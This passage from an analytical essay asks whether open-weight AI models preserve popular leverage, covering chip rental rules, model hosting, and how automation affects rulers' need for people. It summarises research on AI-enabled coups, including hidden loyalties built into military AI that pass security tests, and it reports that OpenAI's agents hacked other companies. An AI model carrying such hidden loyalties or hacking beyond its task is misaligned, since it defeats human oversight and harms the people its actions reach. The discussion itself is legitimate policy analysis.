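- **The International Criminal Court.** The Associated Press reported in May that the court's chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denies that it ever stopped serving the court itself.

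These cases show that a host can stop a service because of a foreign government's sanctions or the host's own rules. A customer running an open-weight model on rented chips faces the same risk, although no public account of these cases describes the loss of such a model. The Israeli case also involved some popular leverage, since Microsoft's employees had pressed the company to act, but it is hard to say how much they contributed because the press reports also put pressure on it.

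Governments have recently begun to regulate rented computing directly. For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that these rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

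The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving such a company. Data centres that were already serving one when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

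The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. If eight H100s can hold the compressed version of Mistral Large 4, a Chinese company could still rent enough to run about 90 copies without reaching the threshold. But training Kimi K2.5 on 750 chips would take more than seven months, based on the earlier rough estimate of 4 million chip-hours. The company could rent from several data centres, but chips that train one model together have to be linked, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final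 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies to linked sites as a whole.

Enforcing the rule requires hosts to identify their customers, including the companies that ultimately own them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises chip suppliers that if a data centre withholds this information, the US government will presume the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes withholding it more cautiously, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Either way, a host that protects its customers' anonymity may have trouble buying more chips.

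The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same bureau had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it such powers, which suggests it doubted that it already had them. It now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

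### Where people get the weights

The US government can quickly cut off users of a closed model. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* describes an unpublished letter of 12 June 2026 that ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Fable returned on 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The order would not have affected anyone running a downloaded model on their own hardware.

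Users need to download a model before it disappears. At 100 megabits a second, a 15-gigabyte model takes about 20 minutes to download, and the 610-gigabyte version of Large 4 takes about 14 hours. Users who hear that a model may disappear can therefore save a copy much faster than an army can stockpile shells. They can also give copies to others without losing their own.

Most people download weights from Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?* puts Hugging Face's revenue at about $150 million a year. The price is around 86 times that, which suggests that Nvidia values the site's position among developers far more than its current income.

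The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control an important channel for distributing AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting rival chips and will not require Nvidia's. Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models from the site run best on its own hardware. The purchase has not cut off any users so far. If Hugging Face removed a model, people could look for it on another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or copy it from someone who had it.

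Governments could also pressure hosts. American officials have considered making companies legally liable for the Chinese models they host, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. They later considered making companies disclose their use of such models, but The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* says that officials have stopped short of restricting the models themselves. The November chip rule even removed an American control on weights that the government had never enforced. That control came from a January 2025 regulation that covered only closed models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

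### Electricity

A gaming card that draws 450 watts nonstop uses about 11 kilowatt-hours a day, which a household can get from solar panels or a small generator. A data centre cannot hide or replace its power supply as easily. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the 3,800 chips that trained Large 4 would need 5.7 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes.

A government can find large users through their electricity use and disconnect them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and chip imports. A government would struggle to cut off one person with a gaming card this way unless it knew who she was or blacked out the whole neighbourhood.

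### New models

Users of downloaded models still depend on developers for better ones. Mondaq reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, existing copies would still work, but many users would lose their main source of new models. If closed models kept improving, a user whose model is four months behind the best of them today would be sixteen months behind after a year without new releases.

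On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government took a step towards controlling open-weight releases by publishing draft export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), they cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters, models trained with 10²⁶ operations, and models among the top ten on international rankings. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives Kimi K3 as an example of a model with 2 trillion parameters.

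The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, and the government promises simple procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. The draft may therefore block very little in practice, but the government could later stop issuing automatic licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the restrictions are still a draft, which China has never required before.

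The Chinese draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. If the government later refused licences for weights, foreign users would have to rely on that access, which the government or the developer could withdraw at any time.

American chip controls can also slow the release of new open models, because several of the main developers are Chinese. Singh quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they could not legally buy. If that is true, stricter enforcement could delay their next models, even for users in countries that the controls don't target.

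### Three users after a cut-off

A person who runs a 30-billion-parameter model on her own gaming card can keep using it even if every supplier refuses to deal with her. The card may fail after a few years, but she can probably find a second-hand one, because gamers own millions of them. In 2023, American export controls barred sales to China of Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its best gaming card, and Nvidia sold a slower version there instead. Her own government is probably the greater danger, because it can confiscate the card.

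A firm that runs an open-weight model on rented chips loses its service immediately if its host cuts it off. If it has kept a copy of the weights, it can take the same model to another host, while a customer of a closed model would have to change models and test everything again. Having a copy protects the firm from a dispute with one host, but much less from American sanctions, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google would all have to comply. The firm would then need a host in a country that ignored the sanctions, and to run Large 4 that host would also need a licence from Mistral.

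The state barred from buying American chips keeps those already in its data centres, and its engineers can go on using models they have downloaded. But it cannot easily expand its computing capacity, and its chips become outdated as other countries buy better ones. China can make its own chips. A small country under the same restrictions, such as Belarus, would have to buy Chinese chips, smuggle American ones or rent a modest number abroad. Of the three users, only the state has been a direct target of the American chip controls, and China has still gone on producing leading open-weight models despite them.

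### Does openness leave power with the owners of infrastructure?

Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that releasing a model does little to reduce the power of large technology companies. They accept that outsiders can inspect, adapt and build on the most open models. But training a large model, or serving one to many people, takes computing power that only a few companies have. Even the non-profit groups that release the most open models usually rent their chips from those companies.

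The same companies also influence how people build AI. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the two main free tools for developing models. Widder and colleagues argue that developers who use such tools learn to work in ways that suit the sponsors' products. Google designed TensorFlow to work well with the chips it rents out. A company can therefore give away software, benefit from outsiders' improvements to it and earn money from the computers that run it.

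The main reply is that people can run models on hardware they own. Widder and colleagues make an exception for "individual tinkering", which has become more important since 2023, as small models have improved. Infrastructure owners have little to withhold from someone whose work can run on a gaming graphics card, but they have much more power over an organisation that needs to serve a million people.

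Competition among suppliers limits the power of any one of them, but not always their power as a group. A firm that leaves Amazon for another host still rents its computing from another company. A state that replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's may escape American controls, but it will depend on a company subject to Chinese law, much as the American rebels replaced British gunpowder with French. Switching still helps if the new supplier has different aims from the old one.

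Smuggling helps large buyers more than ordinary people. A company like Megaspeed can operate across several countries, and a Chinese developer may gain a great deal from a few thousand diverted chips. A group of dissidents is unlikely to have the money or contacts to obtain even eight. If Foster's licensing proposal became law and worked, smuggled chips would be of little use without a valid licence.

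Government supercomputers are another way to reduce dependence on these companies. Widder and colleagues mention BLOOM, an open model that researchers trained on Jean Zay, a supercomputer built for the French government. The researchers did not have to rent computers from Amazon or Microsoft, but they needed the French state to give them time on Jean Zay.

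## Whether AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs

A ministry with thousands of chips can use them to do work that it now pays people to do. If it does, ordinary people may lose leverage even though they have good models of their own. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse.
2. AI can do a growing share of these people's work.
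3. Whoever controls the AI will therefore need fewer people.
4. So refusal will lose force, even where everybody has a cheap model.

When a ruler no longer wants people's work, they can't put pressure on the ruler by withholding it. A free model on every laptop doesn't change this, although by Orwell's rule it should help the common people.

### Coups without accomplices

A general who wants to seize the capital needs officers who will pass on his orders and soldiers who will carry them out. The French officers who revolted against de Gaulle failed partly because their conscripts would not obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle and let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They are writing about AI that is more capable than people across a broad range of work.

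They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace human staff with AI systems that obey him personally. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalty to themselves into systems they supply to the army, such as robots that pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until nobody could stop them. Hidden loyalty is an extreme form of supply control, because the maker still commands the weapon after delivering it.

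Davidson and colleagues propose rules on what AI systems may do for the people who run them, audits to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to corrupt more than one system, much as he now has to win over more than one regiment.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to dictators already in power, who need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. A dictator could manage without these supporters if obedient AI did their work. But he would be exchanging the risk of mutiny for the risk that insiders or hackers take control of an automated army.

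### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people could also lose influence without anybody seizing power. People keep governments and markets roughly in line with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these institutions can't work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

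They consider what a state needs from its people under three headings:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and let them prosper. It has less reason if most of its revenue comes from AI companies' profits.
- **Security.** A government can't afford to antagonise its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from. Individual officers can also refuse orders.
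- **Law.** Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply a rule, and this can soften a harsh one.

AI could take over these jobs even if no official wants a weaker public. A government may adopt it because it costs less than human staff, or because a rival state has adopted it. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to write and interpret laws, and voters would have less effect on what the state did.

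Paying people an income from AI profits would not solve this problem, and might make it worse. Workers on strike withhold something their employer needs. People who live on state payments have nothing similar to withhold, and the state can stop paying them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) sets out a related idea in a formal model of humans and a powerful AI. Human leverage is enough to secure what people need only while

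D + K > h

where *D* is how much the AI depends on humans, *K* is what a conflict with them would cost it, and *h* is the share of resources that humans need. With a ruler in place of the AI, *D* corresponds roughly to refusal and *K* to revolt. Suppose people need 10 per cent of a country's output, and the ruler would lose 8 per cent without their work and 5 per cent in a revolt. The total is 13 per cent, so he does better to meet their needs. If automation cuts the loss from their refusal to 3 per cent, the total falls to 8 per cent, and they have to rely on his goodwill or on laws that still bind him.

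*Artificial Persons* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from political philosophy. John Rawls thought that questions of justice arise where people can cooperate and need to, and the paper points out that the usual argument for accepting fair terms may not hold for a party that no longer needs to cooperate.

### Who would hold power instead

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that gradual change would leave every human powerless. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that states would have less incentive to look after citizens whose work had lost its value. But he argues that somebody would still own the AI systems and receive the income from them, and that truthful AI advisers could warn the owners if they were about to lose control. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among capital owners, executives and officials.

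In notes he calls very rough, Davidson guesses that a world where all humans lose power, even though AI does what its owners want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with aims of its own. A defender of the gradual argument could answer that holding an office doesn't guarantee power. Ministers make nearly all the decisions in the British King's name, though he still holds his office. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and deposition, which looks more like a seizure than a gradual loss. The disagreement matters little for popular leverage, because most people lose theirs in both accounts.

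The economist Tyler Cowen expects a more decentralised future. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks why AI would not have many competing owners when people can copy the Chinese model DeepSeek so cheaply. He adds that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that this rarely does him much harm because the rich and powerful seldom act together. Such competition may well prevent a single worldwide ruler, but it gives people less protection from their own government, which doesn't need to collude with anyone to replace its police with AI.

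Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual account includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, such as organised opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs may act while employers and governments still need them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, but they don't estimate how strong this effect would be compared with the opposition.

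Matthew Barnett questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. In a comment on a forum copy of the paper posted by Kulveit (2025), he notes that the aristocracy declined during the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. However, aristocrats lost influence to larger groups whose work and taxes the state needed, whereas an automated state would move influence away from such groups.

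### States that already need few of their people

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Such a state can avoid taxing most people and use its money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, uses the same comparison, listing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on jobs, subsidies and services for their citizens. The two monarchies fit a narrower version of the argument, in which a ruler with plenty of money may give his people a comfortable life but little say in government.

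Norway's history suggests that rights can survive when the state comes to depend less on its people. Norway was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. It is only a partial test, because the state still taxes its workers. But a government's need for its people may matter more when they are first winning their rights than after courts, parties and habits protect those rights. If so, AI would be a greater danger to people who don't yet have the vote.

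### Crews for uncrewed weapons

Taking the pilot out of an aircraft doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people it needs. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, while an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 for a mission. A mission is much shorter than a day, so these figures overstate the difference, but 168 people is still a large crew. AI could take over much of the work of watching the drone's video sooner than it could take over engine repairs.

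Small drones need people too. President Zelensky said that Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 involved about as many operators as drones. By then Ukraine was using enormous numbers of drones but was still short of soldiers. Software that steers a drone for the last part of its flight may let one operator manage several, but people still have to carry the drones to the front, arm them and launch them.

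A crew's leverage over a ruler depends on its contact with the people under attack as well as on its size. A soldier facing a crowd may recognise his neighbours and refuse to shoot, while a mechanic at a distant air base may never learn whom the drone attacked. A ruler could therefore employ as many people as before and still be safer from refusal, because fewer of them would have to face the people he wanted to harm. In Andreski's terms, this would make suppression easier without reducing the military participation ratio.

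*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper. It raises the question of whether automated weapons could leave room for the kind of human disobedience that has helped to prevent nuclear war. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false and reported it as a malfunction. The paper suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Such an agreement would also preserve some of the leverage that soldiers on both sides have over their own governments.

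### The cost of watching a population

Surveillance probably gives AI more scope to replace people than fighting does. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of some 16 million, as well as a great many informers. Suppose a government wanted a model to read everything that 16 million people wrote, at 3,000 tokens per person per day. At the $0.70 per million tokens that Mistral charges for text sent to Large 4, the bill would be

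16,000,000 × 3,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.70 = $33,600 a day

or about $12 million a year. At $20,000 each, that would pay about 600 officials.

The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 16,000 false alarms a day. If each officer could check 20 a day, the government would need 800 officers, who would cost more than the model. Even so, the whole system would cost about $28 million a year, compared with $1.8 billion for 91,000 officials on the same pay. But besides reading, the Stasi's staff followed people, questioned them and guarded prisoners, which a language model can't do.

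There is some evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This doesn't mean that a government needs fewer police, since every new suspect gives the police more work.

A government that discourages opposition early needs to make fewer arrests. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research on how authoritarian governments use propaganda and censorship as a cheap alternative to open repression, and use harassment to deter wider opposition. If AI makes these methods even cheaper, it could reduce the need for riot police even if it does none of their work.

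### When fewer people can refuse

Partial automation can increase the leverage of the people who remain. For example, a security service that has 100,000 staff and needs at least 80,000 to function fails only if more than 20,000 refuse to work. If AI takes over most of the work and the service keeps only 10,000 staff, of whom it needs at least 8,000, just over 2,000 refusals are enough.

But the ruler can buy the loyalty of a small staff more easily. Doubling the pay of 100,000 people who earn $20,000 a year would cost him $2 billion annually, while doubling the pay of 10,000 would cost $200 million. He can also choose and watch them more closely. Like gunners or mercenaries, the staff may use their leverage only to improve their own position.

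Wages could follow a similar path. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, while people still do the tasks that AI can't, and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers might therefore seem to be gaining bargaining power shortly before they lose it.

### The AI employees' letter

The engineers and researchers who build AI may be the hardest people for an automated government to replace. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

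Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that more than 1,100 people from nearly a dozen companies had signed the letter. The total had reached 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August. Even the larger number is tiny compared with an army, but the letter quickly attracted support from the companies. Anthropic welcomed it the same day. OpenAI also endorsed it and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

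It is hard to tell how much of this support the employees won through their own leverage. No signatory promised to stop work if the government ignored the request. Many of the people the employees worked for also signed. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders among the signatories. These employers were probably not making a concession to their employees by signing.

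The request was also modest. thezvi stresses that it asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, which made it easier for people with different views to sign. In *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, Engadget doubted that the government would act and thought the employees must have known this. OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the pause to an incident in which the company's AI agents hacked other companies. OpenAI had disclosed that incident a week before the letter.

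The employees turned to the government partly because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it alone refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated it a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours, according to Firstpost. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to also resist the department's pressure.

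Anthropic's refusal may still have made a difference. The government could replace the company quickly, but it apparently didn't get a supplier without limits. OpenAI's agreement contained similar limits on paper, though their effect depends on whether anyone enforces them.

These employees may soon lose their leverage. According to their letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, they will need fewer of the employees who signed the letter.

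AI companies also do not always want what users of free models want. A few days before the letter, Anthropic called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to Willison, although it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Such a crackdown could make it harder for open models to catch up, even if it improved security.

### What widely held models could add

A cheap model could help people organise, for example by explaining a labour law or helping a strike committee work out which jobs an employer most needs done. But even a perfectly organised strike has little effect if the employer can do without the strikers. Movements of the past decade gained tools for gathering crowds quickly, yet in Chenoweth's figures they succeeded less often than earlier movements.

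Rulers can also use AI to make it harder for people to organise and refuse together. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval and gain from dividing the public. They divide it faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper, though competition between elites can weaken or reverse this effect. The result comes from a mathematical model, not from observed campaigns.

Models could be more useful for scrutinizing the government, which people can do even if the ruler doesn't need their work. A journalist could use one to search thousands of leaked pages for a hidden payment. Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI that represented their political interests could solve many of the problems of overseeing an AI-run government. People would still need access to the government's records, and courts or elections through which to act on what they found, and a model can't supply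 these.

A newspaper or a union could use a model to find weaknesses in its own computers before the police or a hostile company did. The same skill could help people attack an automated state, as the researchers' cheap attacks on Firefox suggest. If a government replaced soldiers with software, its opponents might be less able to weaken it by refusing to serve, but somewhat more able to revolt by attacking its computers. But the government would have more chips to defend itself with, and a foreign state would probably be better than any group of citizens at breaking in.

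There is very little evidence so far that cheap models have made a ruler concede anything. Gladstein's example of a dissident with a model on her laptop shows what someone could do, and researchers controlled the Firefox experiment. A stronger test would compare similar campaigns with and without such models, and record whether the government still needed the people taking part.
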